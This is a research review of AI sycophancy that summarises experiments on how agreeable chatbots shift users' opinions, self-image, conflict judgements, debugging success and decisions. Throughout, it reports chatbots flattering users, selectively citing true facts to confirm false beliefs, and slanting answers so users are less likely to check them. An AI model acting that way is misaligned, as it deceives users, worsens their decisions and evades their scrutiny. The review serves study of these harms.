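Knowing that a chatbot may be sycophantic protects a user well, though not completely. Catastrophic spirals fell from as many as half of conversations to around one in a hundred. At sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, but they became less common from 60% upward. A user soon notices when a chatbot agrees with nearly everything, so she stops relying on it and stays undecided. A chatbot that flatters her only some of the time stays credible enough to mislead her. Selective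 use of true facts was harder to detect than invention, so an informed user was worse off with a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than with one that made things up.

A general result in probability theory explains why the numbers are so small. Someone who starts undecided and has a correct model of her source can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible. So a higher risk at some rates must come with a lower risk at others. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase in risk could affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

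Conlon and Schwardmann reach a more reassuring conclusion with a different model. Their AI estimates the right answer, then shifts its estimate toward the side the user already favors. The user doesn't know the exact size of the shift, but she knows the average, so she subtracts that and treats what remains as evidence.

Suppose two managers are estimating how long a database move will take. One expects 100 days and the other 160. The assistant's own estimate is 130 days, but it moves its answer 10 days toward each manager's estimate, telling the first 120 and the second 140. If both managers expect this 10-day adjustment, they can undo it and recover the 130. Each then averages 130 with their own estimate, so they settle on 115 and 145. The gap between them shrinks from 60 days to 30, as it would have if the assistant had told them both 130.

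Managers who expected no shading would settle on 110 and 150. They are still closer together than before, but the gap is 40 days instead of 30. In general:

change in the gap = weight on the AI's estimate × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

The slant misleads people only to the extent that they don't expect it, and it drives them apart only when the unexpected part is more than half the initial gap between them. The managers start 60 days apart, so that would take more than 30 days of unexpected slant. If the assistant slanted its estimates by 40 days, telling one manager 90 and the other 170, and neither suspected it, they would end up 70 days apart.

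Flattery can do harm even when the user expects it. If assistants vary a lot in how much they flatter, a sensible user can't be sure how much to correct for it, so she gives the advice less weight. She is not misled on average, but she gets less out of an estimate that might have been useful.

### The assumption that divides the models

The models' results differ mainly because the user knows different things about slant in each. The user in Batista and Griffiths's model takes each example as a fair sample of the world, as does the uninformed user in the simulations. The user in Conlon and Schwardmann's model knows the average slant before she reads the reply. The informed user in the simulations knows that slant is possible but has to learn how much there is.

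Knowing about the slant helps a user most when the reply also contains useful information. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model it always does, because the AI adds its slant to a real estimate. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the AI's examples depend only on what the user said. A manager who knew this would see that the assistant was equally likely to name a successful company whether or not her plan was safe, so she would leave her belief at 0.6. She would avoid false confidence but learn nothing. An actual assistant probably falls between these cases, since a reply that favors the user's plan can also contain facts she didn't know.

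In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice from a sycophantic chatbot drew people with opposite leanings closer together. This is consistent with users discounting what they hear, but it doesn't show that they do, because in the model even unsuspecting users converge when the slant is moderate. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which would fit if experience teaches users how much to discount. But frequent users may also differ from others in many other ways.

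Users may also find it hard to learn how much slant to expect. The manager sees only the reply to her own message. To measure the slant, she would have to ask the same question while claiming the opposite preference, or wait until the move is finished and compare the result with the estimate.

An AI's answers may stay slanted toward users' beliefs even when users understand the slant. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company that wants users to believe its AI is as accurate as advertised. A user can't observe this directly, so she judges each answer by how likely an accurate AI would be to give it, and sometimes checks the facts. In this model, the company never does best by always reporting the AI's best estimate. If users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, the company does better with answers that stay close to what they already believe.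 For example, if a manager has said she expects 100 days and the AI's best estimate is 140, she is less likely to investigate an answer of 120. The slant persists even though she knows the company's policy, because it comes from what she chooses to check. In this model, the company would have less reason to flatter a user who checked expected answers as readily as surprising ones.

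## What does a flattering assistant do to people's opinions and self-image?

People respond to flattery from a computer even when they know it is empty. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass had 41 people work on a joint task with a computer that gave them either praise or neutral feedback. Some of those who received praise knew it had nothing to do with how well they had done. Compared with people who got neutral feedback, they still felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought more highly of the computer, much like people who believed the praise was sincere.

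Chan and Sengupta found something similar in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), where a department store's leaflet complimented readers on their dress sense. Readers could see that the store wanted to sell them something, and they discounted the compliment when they gave a considered opinion of the store. But they still had a favourable gut reaction, which influenced their later behaviour more than the considered opinion did.

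So even if the manager knows her assistant is biased and discounts its compliment on her database plan, she may still come away thinking better of the assistant, and perhaps of herself. But these experiments measured how people felt about the flatterer and themselves. They did not test whether flattery changes people's beliefs about disputed matters, such as who was at fault in a quarrel.

### Who was in the right?

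Cheng and colleagues found that AI models often side with people whom Reddit users had blamed, and they also tested how this support affects people. In one experiment, 804 Americans each imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four, but participants did not know this. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Finally, they rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

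In another experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of what they had done. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
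|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The reported percentages imply that people in the imagined conflicts rated how right they were at about 3.3 after criticism and 5.3 after endorsement, so the typical rating moved from below the midpoint of the scale to above it. With real conflicts, the ratings were about 4.2 and 5.2. The difference was smaller probably because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels and know details the chatbot wasn't given. The effect on trust shrank much less.

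The messages participants wrote to the other person showed the same pattern. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Apologising to an imaginary person is easy, but participants wrote in their own words, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a quirk of the rating scale.

Cheng and her co-authors also made half of the replies to the imagined conflicts warm and human-like, and the other half neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant that calmly tells someone she did nothing wrong may therefore influence her as much as one that says so warmly.

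The proposed explanation is that sycophantic replies may keep the user's attention on her own grievances by leaving out the other person's point of view. These replies were significantly less likely to mention or consider that point of view, but the experiments did not vary this separately from endorsement of the user. A direct test would need replies that take the user's side and still describe how things looked to the other person.

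A bigger difficulty is that the sycophantic AI was compared only with one that disapproved, never with a neutral AI or no AI at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Even so, the one-point difference in the real conflicts could have arisen because endorsement made people surer, because criticism made them less sure, or both. Nobody established who had been at fault in those conflicts, so some people who left the chat feeling vindicated may have been right.

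In an experiment described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people considered conflict scenarios after one conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less. Both this result and the earlier one could be true, because feeling in the right is not quite the same as blaming someone else. But the null result counts against the proposed mechanism, and it suggests that much of the earlier difference came from the criticism.

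### Political opinions

Conversations about politics allow a cleaner test because researchers can record people's opinions beforehand and have a comparison group chat about something unrelated. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. For some participants, the researchers told the chatbot to validate their view of gun control. For others, they told it to challenge that view or gave it no special instructions. A control group chatted with it about owning dogs and cats.

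Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that a chatbot that validated people's views made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot that challenged people's views reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. Disagreement therefore accounted for nearly half of the roughly 5-point gap in extremity between the two chatbots.

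GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do when told to agree, rather than what it does in ordinary use. One possible reason for the lack of a significant increase is that developers train models to give balanced answers on divisive political questions such as gun control. A model may be much more likely to take sides in a personal dispute, such as a quarrel with a sister.

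The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of validation and facts separately. The chatbots agreed or disagreed with the participant, either with or without supplying facts. People who talked with an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked with a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

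This fits the mathematical models of agreeable assistants, in which a biased selection of true examples is enough to strengthen a false belief. It also suggests that users who want to protect their opinions should worry less about compliments and more about which facts the assistant gives them.

### Agreeable in manner, opposed in substance

If facts change opinions and validation changes enjoyment, an assistant should be able to flatter people while arguing against them. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in spoken conversations. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK how far feminism had gone, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far, told it to maintain the opposite, or gave it no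 position. They did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

| Position given to the model | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| None | −0.37 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |

Even with no assigned position, the model moved people toward "not far enough", which would be expected of a model with its own opinion but not of a purely sycophantic one. People who started on the other side tended to move further, both with this default version and with the one that argued for "not far enough", so opinions moved closer together.

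The model praised the user's insight in at least 94% of conversations, whichever position it had. Frantzi and her co-authors used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify whether each conversation was sycophantic overall. A conversation counted as sycophantic if the AI avoided any real challenge, either by agreeing or by softening its objections until they were barely noticeable. Gemini classified 87% of the conversations in which the model had a position to defend as sycophantic, and 98% of those in which it had none.

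Sycophancy in this sense had no detectable association with opinion change, but it was associated with a stronger feeling that the AI shared the user's views, a better mood and a higher rating of the AI's persuasiveness. Participants were evidently poor judges of how much a conversation had changed their minds, since their ratings of persuasiveness did not differ between the three versions of the model, although one had moved opinion more than twice as far as either of the others.

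The null result for opinion change is weaker evidence than it looks. Sycophancy was not randomly assigned, and only roughly 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, with a 95% range of about −0.5 to +0.4, which includes effects as large as the one from arguing that feminism had gone too far. An average shift would also miss sycophancy's expected effect, since confirming people's existing views would move the two sides in opposite directions. However, Frantzi and colleagues tested whether the association depended on people's starting opinions and found no significant evidence that it did.

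The model also argued differently for each side. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it brought in new evidence in 98% of conversations and usually responded to people's reasons, whether or not they agreed with it. When it argued the opposite, it hedged and changed the subject more often, and it responded to the reasons of 92% of the users who agreed with it but only 25% of those who didn't. This may reflect a leaning the model acquired in training, or good arguments for that side may be harder to find. The study covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

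### Do people come to think more of themselves?

A chatbot that agrees with people about a topic like gun control can also raise their opinion of themselves. Rathje and colleagues asked participants how they compared with the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Most people already tend to rate themselves above average on such questions, and sycophantic chatbots raised the ratings further.

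In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and her co-authors, 1,364 Americans discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. At the end, the sycophantic-AI group did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person than the neutral-AI group did (d = 0.06, p = 0.263). They were slightly more inclined to rate themselves above people in their own lives, but this difference was not statistically significant either (d = 0.11, p = 0.080). Intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one might be wrong, was practically the same in both groups.

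The two studies differ in subject, length and what they compare the sycophantic AI with, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Both results would fit a rise in self-regard that fades soon after a conversation. The choice of comparison probably matters too, as it did for certainty. Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging AI, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one. The evidence that flattering assistants lastingly raise people's opinion of themselves is therefore weak.

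### Why people go back to it

The evidence that people like agreeable assistants is much more consistent. In the experiments with personal conflicts, people trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the political experiments, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who think their own view is correct have little reason to suspect bias in a source that shares it.

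Ibrahim and colleagues also tested which AI people choose when they can compare several. In this experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels and in random order, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that theirs was the most objective. So some people can tell the difference when they compare the AIs, but many still prefer the one that they feel understands them.

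Preferring a flattering assistant may lead people to think less. Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem they cared about with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a post on a Korean blog that uses AI to help write its articles, reports that participants enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, while those with the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further. The post does not give the size of these effects. Longer messages could mean deeper thought, but people may also write more just to defend themselves against an objection. The experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

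Lee also reports that the default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. This need not conflict with the gun-control experiment, in which GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes more extreme. Lee measured enjoyment and effort in conversations about relationships, while the gun-control experiment measured political attitudes. A default assistant could easily be pleasant enough to satisfy people while giving them a fairly balanced set of facts about gun laws.

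### Three weeks of agreement

The longer experiment by Ibrahim and her co-authors examined how consulting an assistant about personal matters affects people's relationships with friends and family, who may tell them what the assistant doesn't. People in three groups had 12 conversations with an AI over three weeks, and a fourth group used no AI. The researchers chose topics where validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three versions of the AI ran on GPT-4o. Its ordinary replies leaned toward agreement, so the researchers had to pass each of the neutral version's replies through the model a second time to remove validating language.

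Smaller experiments had already suggested why an agreeable AI might compete with friends. When 228 people rated the support they wanted in a personal difficulty, they wanted care and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but practical information about equally from both. Yet when 391 others discussed a problem with an AI, the sycophantic version gave them more care (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73) than the neutral one, but no more information. After a similar conversation, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem (d = 0.18), and they felt less need to discuss it further (d = 0.26).

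Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real-world social contact than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others. People with the sycophantic AI were also almost as inclined to consult it for advice as to consult friends and family, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

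Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing how well the AI and other people understand them. The neutral group felt more understood by others than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, this narrowing accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction, whereas feeling understood by the AI did not account for it on its own. The analysis can't prove that the narrower gap lowered satisfaction, because the researchers controlled which AI people used but not how understood they felt.

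The drop in satisfaction is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, although the researchers had registered it in advance. The drop is also a difference between two AI groups. The people without AI completed only the opening and closing surveys, so the ratings collected in between can't be compared with theirs, and some of the gap could come from the neutral AI making people more content with their friends. However, the effects on the main outcomes were no stronger among people with weak social ties or high prior trust in AI advice, so they don't seem to depend on a vulnerable minority. Although the AI had no memory of previous conversations, people felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version.

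## Do agreeable assistants lead to worse decisions and problem solving?

People can enjoy an assistant's approval, and even grow surer of an opinion, without acting any differently. The manager might like hearing that her plan is sound and still decide to move the records in stages. Two experiments on what people did after talking with an agreeable chatbot seem to have conflicting results. In the first, students who used a sycophantic chatbot made almost no progress on a technical problem. In the second, people gave more accurate answers after talking with a sycophantic chatbot than they did on their own.

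### Debugging with a chatbot that never objects

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to fix. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

One program for predicting which citizens earn a high income contained four planted errors. The most serious was in the data, which had about ten low earners for every high earner. A model trained on such data can label everyone a low earner and still be right 91% of the time. The fix is to change one setting so that, during training, a mistake about a high earner counts ten times as much as one about a low earner.

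Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and produced each reply in two steps. First, a hidden model read the student's message and a list of the planted errors and their fixes, and noted what the student seemed to believe and misunderstand. A second model then wrote the reply using these notes, without access to the list. In the sycophantic version, the second model's instructions were to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct them or suggest an alternative. The other version had no such instructions, and the notes alone made it more likely to correct students.

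Suppose a student suspects that the income program fails because its variables are on different scales. Differences in scale can harm some kinds of model, but not the kind used here. The sycophantic chatbot would praise the idea and write code to rescale the variables, which wouldn't fix the program. The other chatbot would probably explain that scale doesn't matter here and bring up the shortage of high earners.

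Bo and colleagues tested the repaired programs on fresh data and scored them on a scale where 0% means no better than the faulty original and 100% means as good as a version with every error fixed. Students' programs scored 49% on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% score was not significantly different from no improvement.

Similar shares of the students' questions contained a misconception with both chatbots, and the students followed the advice about equally often. But they spent 47% of their time with the sycophantic chatbot over-relying on it, compared with 3% with the other, typically by acting on a mistaken idea that the chatbot had confirmed. One student received irrelevant code for a mistaken idea, took the chatbot's approval as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards,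 "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

The students also rated twelve statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot weakened their mistaken beliefs, while the sycophantic one left them about as strong as before. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly, so the corrections mainly affected how sure the students were. Some students resisted correction altogether. One insisted that a model with only six variables could not be overfitting (memorising its training data) and rated the chatbot unreliable because it said otherwise.

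Afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) could not name any difference between the chatbots related to agreeableness. Twelve had noticed no difference, and five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Yet they thought their program had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, and that this chatbot had done more to help them consider alternatives. They seem to have had some sense of the outcome without connecting it to the chatbot's agreeableness, and some blamed their own questions.

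The sample of 24 students is small, but each student used both chatbots, so differences in skill between students largely cancel out. The effect is probably real, but it could be modest or very large, since the test statistics imply a 95% range of about 17 to 72 percentage points for the difference in improvement.

The design of the chatbots is a bigger problem. Both had notes about the student, such as "underestimates the impact of class imbalance", that gave away much of the answer. An ordinary assistant would not have these notes. The sycophantic chatbot was told not to reveal them, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this difference between the chatbots may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy. They also told students to start from their own theories. In pilot tests, people who simply asked what was wrong with the code got similar help from both chatbots.

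Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the result doesn't establish that a sycophantic chatbot is worse than none. Students working alone for 15 minutes might have improved their programs by 5%, or not at all.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann, whose comparison of 102 models found no rise in sycophancy since 2024, also ran an experiment that included a group without a chatbot. They took 30 decision tasks from an existing collection, so they could not pick ones that would favour a particular result. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste or values, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger.

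In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each completed ten of the tasks. For each task, they read the instructions and said which of two ways they were leaning. They then decided without a chat, after a few minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after a few minutes with a more sycophantic version of it. Every participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks. The sycophantic version differed only in having an added instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning" and in their reasons. Each chat began with a ready-made message stating the person's leaning, which few people edited, so the chatbot was nearly always told which view to agree with.

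One of the tasks is a public goods game. Three strangers each have $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.2 and split it equally. Each person therefore gets back only 40 cents of every dollar they put in, but if all three contribute everything, they each end up with $3.60.

Conlon and Schwardmann call the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings "divergence", and measure how the chat changes it. Suppose that, without a chat, people who lean toward contributing a lot give $2.20 on average and people who lean the other way give $0.80, a gap of $1.40. If the averages after a chat are $2.05 and $0.95, the gap has shrunk by $0.30 to $1.10. To compare tasks with different units, the researchers divide this change by the standard deviation of choices made without a chat. If that is $1.20, the change is −0.25 standard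 deviations, which counts as convergence.

In one conversation, a participant was leaning toward contributing little. The standard chatbot explained the 40-cent return and the $3.60 that everyone would get if all contributed fully. When asked what it would do, it replied that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, but that it would probably contribute a moderate amount. The participant gave $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning gave nothing after talking to the more sycophantic version, which advised trusting one's instincts and offered no argument for contributing. Two conversations prove little, but they illustrate how the chatbots differed.

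The researchers counted arguments the same way as in their comparison of models, and found that the standard chatbot gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Even so, the people who talked to it ended up closer to agreement with each other than those who had no chat.

| Compared with no chat | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
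| Change in the gap between choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in errors on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Change in the gap in certainty about which side was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |

*All changes are in standard deviations.*

The gap without a chat was 1.03 standard deviations. The standard chatbot reduced it by about a fifth, with both groups moving by roughly the same amount. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on the gap. The 95% range for its effect was about −0.10 to +0.04, so if it widened the gap at all, it probably did so only slightly. The added sycophancy removed most of the convergence seen with the standard chatbot.

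The 0.22 figure is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and people who lean toward an option usually choose it, so almost any disturbance, including random error, will narrow the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured how certain people were about their choices in these tasks, instead of the choices themselves, the convergence fell to about 0.14, still clearly different from zero.

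After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people with opposite leanings disagreed more firmly about which side was right, even though their choices were no further apart (last row of the table). The paper gives this result little attention, but it best supports the usual worry about flattery. A single decision may not reveal the harm. For example, someone who is surer of an investment might put in the same amount today but be slower to get out when it goes wrong.

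On the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank after they talked to the standard chatbot, which is evidence that their judgment improved. The improvement with the more sycophantic chatbot is less certain, and falls to 0.04 when the analysis adjusts for differences between people and tasks. On the other 23 tasks, people may have good reasons to differ, so convergence doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. A cautious investor and a bold one, for example, may be right to hold different portfolios. People also felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but this is a poor sign of quality because their confidence rose even more with the more sycophantic chatbot.

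Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices apart. Only 10% predicted convergence as large as the actual result. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about sycophancy just before they asked for these predictions, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

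### Why the choices moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann think the main reason is the information a chatbot gives the user. When 62% of its arguments support her, the other 38% may include some that are new to her. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more checkable facts. In tasks with a correct answer, choices also converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer.

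Participants influenced what the chatbot said, so these patterns could partly reflect who was open to changing their mind. A person with doubts might ask for the other side of the argument and then act on it. The researchers therefore also looked at the chatbot's first reply to each ready-made message, because participants could not have influenced that reply. Tasks in which it was more one-sided also showed less convergence.

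Several other explanations had little support. If a chat simply gave people time to think, longer chats should have produced more convergence, but they did not. The number of questions the chatbot asked made no difference either. Opposing and supporting arguments carried about equal weight, which counts against the idea that opposing ones mattered more because people had already thought of the supporting ones. Nor did opposing arguments work better when more supporting ones accompanied them, as they should have if agreement made criticism easier to accept.

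The results count against another possible explanation, that people saw through the flattery and reacted against it. If they had, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less. This is the strongest of the tests because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, while the other tests rely on correlations within the conversations.

Of the three aspects of sycophancy the researchers measured, the balance of arguments predicted people's choices best and flattery predicted them worst. This is consistent with the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which an agreeable chatbot made views more extreme only when it supplied facts.

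### Do people want more flattery?

Participants in the studies of personal conflicts and politics preferred sycophantic chatbots, but Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight preference for a standard chatbot over a more sycophantic one. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. The request had a small chance of taking effect, which gave people some reason to answer honestly. These differences are tiny, but they don't suggest that people wanted more flattery than the standard chatbot gave them.

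The earlier studies compared a sycophantic chatbot with a challenging or neutral one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one. People could well prefer some agreement to none without wanting more than current assistants give them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made both comparisons in one study. They tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one with no special instructions, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On questions in which users state a view, the accuracy-first version agreed with the user 55% of the time, the default version 72% and the strongly sycophantic version 90%. When a simulated user kept pushing back on factual questions, these three versions were accurate 82%, 60% and 9% of the time, respectively.

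The researchers then had 200 people each use one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the default. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, so approval seems to rise with agreeableness up to roughly the level of a current assistant and then level off. But with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for more flattery.

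Users may like an assistant less if a company makes it less sycophantic. But the same evidence suggests that users' approval gives companies little reason to make assistants much more sycophantic than they are now.

Naveed and Fain had another 198 people draft two practical emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revise them after feedback from one of the four versions. A model graded the emails without information on which version each person had used, and there was no significant difference in final quality. A short complaint leaves less room for a hidden misconception than a faulty program does. An experiment of this size would also often miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

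### How much of the conflict remains?

The debugging experiment and the study of 30 decisions seem to contradict each other mostly because they use different comparison groups. Bo and colleagues compared two chatbots, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares a chatbot with none. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared two chatbots with each other, and the more sycophantic one did less to bring choices together and may have done less for accuracy, which is consistent with the debugging experiment. Both results could hold for the same assistant. The manager might make a better decision with a somewhat sycophantic assistant than with no help, and a better one still with a franker assistant. The comparison group also matters for the findings on personal conflicts, because Cheng and colleagues compared their sycophantic chatbot only with a disapproving one.

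The studies also differed in how extreme the sycophancy was. Bo and colleagues' chatbot was instructed never to offer an alternative, whereas even Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version devoted 23% of its arguments to the other side. In the political experiments, too, GPT-4o made attitudes more extreme when instructed to validate them, but not significantly so by default.

However, default assistants are not always harmless. In the number puzzle from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, few people who used a default assistant found the rule. Its examples fitted their guesses, so they gave little information about whether the guesses were right. By contrast, a chatbot that explains how a public goods game pays out gives facts that don't depend on the user's leaning. The amount of such independent information in a reply may matter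 more than how agreeable the reply is. This would explain why the sycophantic chatbot in the debugging experiment was so unhelpful, since its replies left out the information it had about what the students had misunderstood.

Incentives might also matter. In 24 of the 30 decision tasks, people's choices could affect real payments, which gave them a reason to ignore flattery. The students who debugged programs received the same gift card however well they did, and people who discuss a quarrel in an experiment lose nothing by concluding that they were right. But none of these studies varied the payments, so this explanation is a guess. The students' results also suggest that motivation is not enough, because even motivated people can fail to recognise a wrong answer.

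The last difference is how closely the matter relates to a person's identity. Most people don't define themselves by contributing $1.61 to a shared fund, but they do care about being a good friend or a loyal partisan. In an earlier version of their paper, Conlon and Schwardmann called the effect "depolarization", a word associated with politics, although most of the tasks concerned money, estimates or games. They now say explicitly that flattery could do more harm where identity is at stake.

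Their own data neither confirm nor rule this out. The gap shrank by 0.07 standard deviations in tasks with a moral or social side, which was not significantly different from zero, and by 0.16 in the other tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task was not significant either. Political subjects do not always lead to divergence. In the spoken conversations about feminism that Frantzi and colleagues studied, the default model brought opinions closer together, although it rarely challenged anyone openly.

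Experience with AI may also offer some protection. In the decision tasks, choices converged by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. In the debugging experiment, the sycophantic chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who used AI more. But 15 of the 24 students used AI daily, which left only nine less frequent users for comparison.

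A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, could separate some of these explanations. Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are studying AI advice on economically important decisions. They distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which the AI changes its stance by moving its answer toward the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which consists of flattery and reassurance and is mainly a matter of demeanour.

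The project has three stages: measuring both kinds of sycophancy in leading models, then testing how far different levels of it shift people's opinions, and how they affect the quality of decisions. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* cites a 2026 benchmark by Raux and colleagues that covers both kinds, but LaMontagne reports no results on people's decisions.

The MIT researchers vary both kinds in the AI's answers and ask people at the start how confident they are, so their results may show whether sycophancy helps some users and harms others. Raux suggests that some people respond better to advice given kindly and supportively, and Zuo suggests that an unsure new employee might benefit from more encouragement than a seasoned manager would. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that supportive arguments made opposing ones more effective, but they looked only at correlations across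 all participants, which could hide a benefit for the least confident.

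## When does a good impression of the AI replace checking its answer?

An assistant that never flatters can still mislead people, and it may have misled the manager who copied a polished table of costs into her budget. But she may have had other reasons for not checking the table besides a good impression of the assistant. Adding up a long column takes time, she may have had no better figures to compare it with, and an assistant that has usually been right deserves some trust.

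Experiments often don't show why people accept an AI's wrong answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies they compare examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. An increase in accepted wrong answers doesn't by itself show whether people checked less, or why.

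### Length and a confident tone

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and it tends to be right more often when its chosen answer has a high probability. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information reaches them. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, each with the model's usual explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

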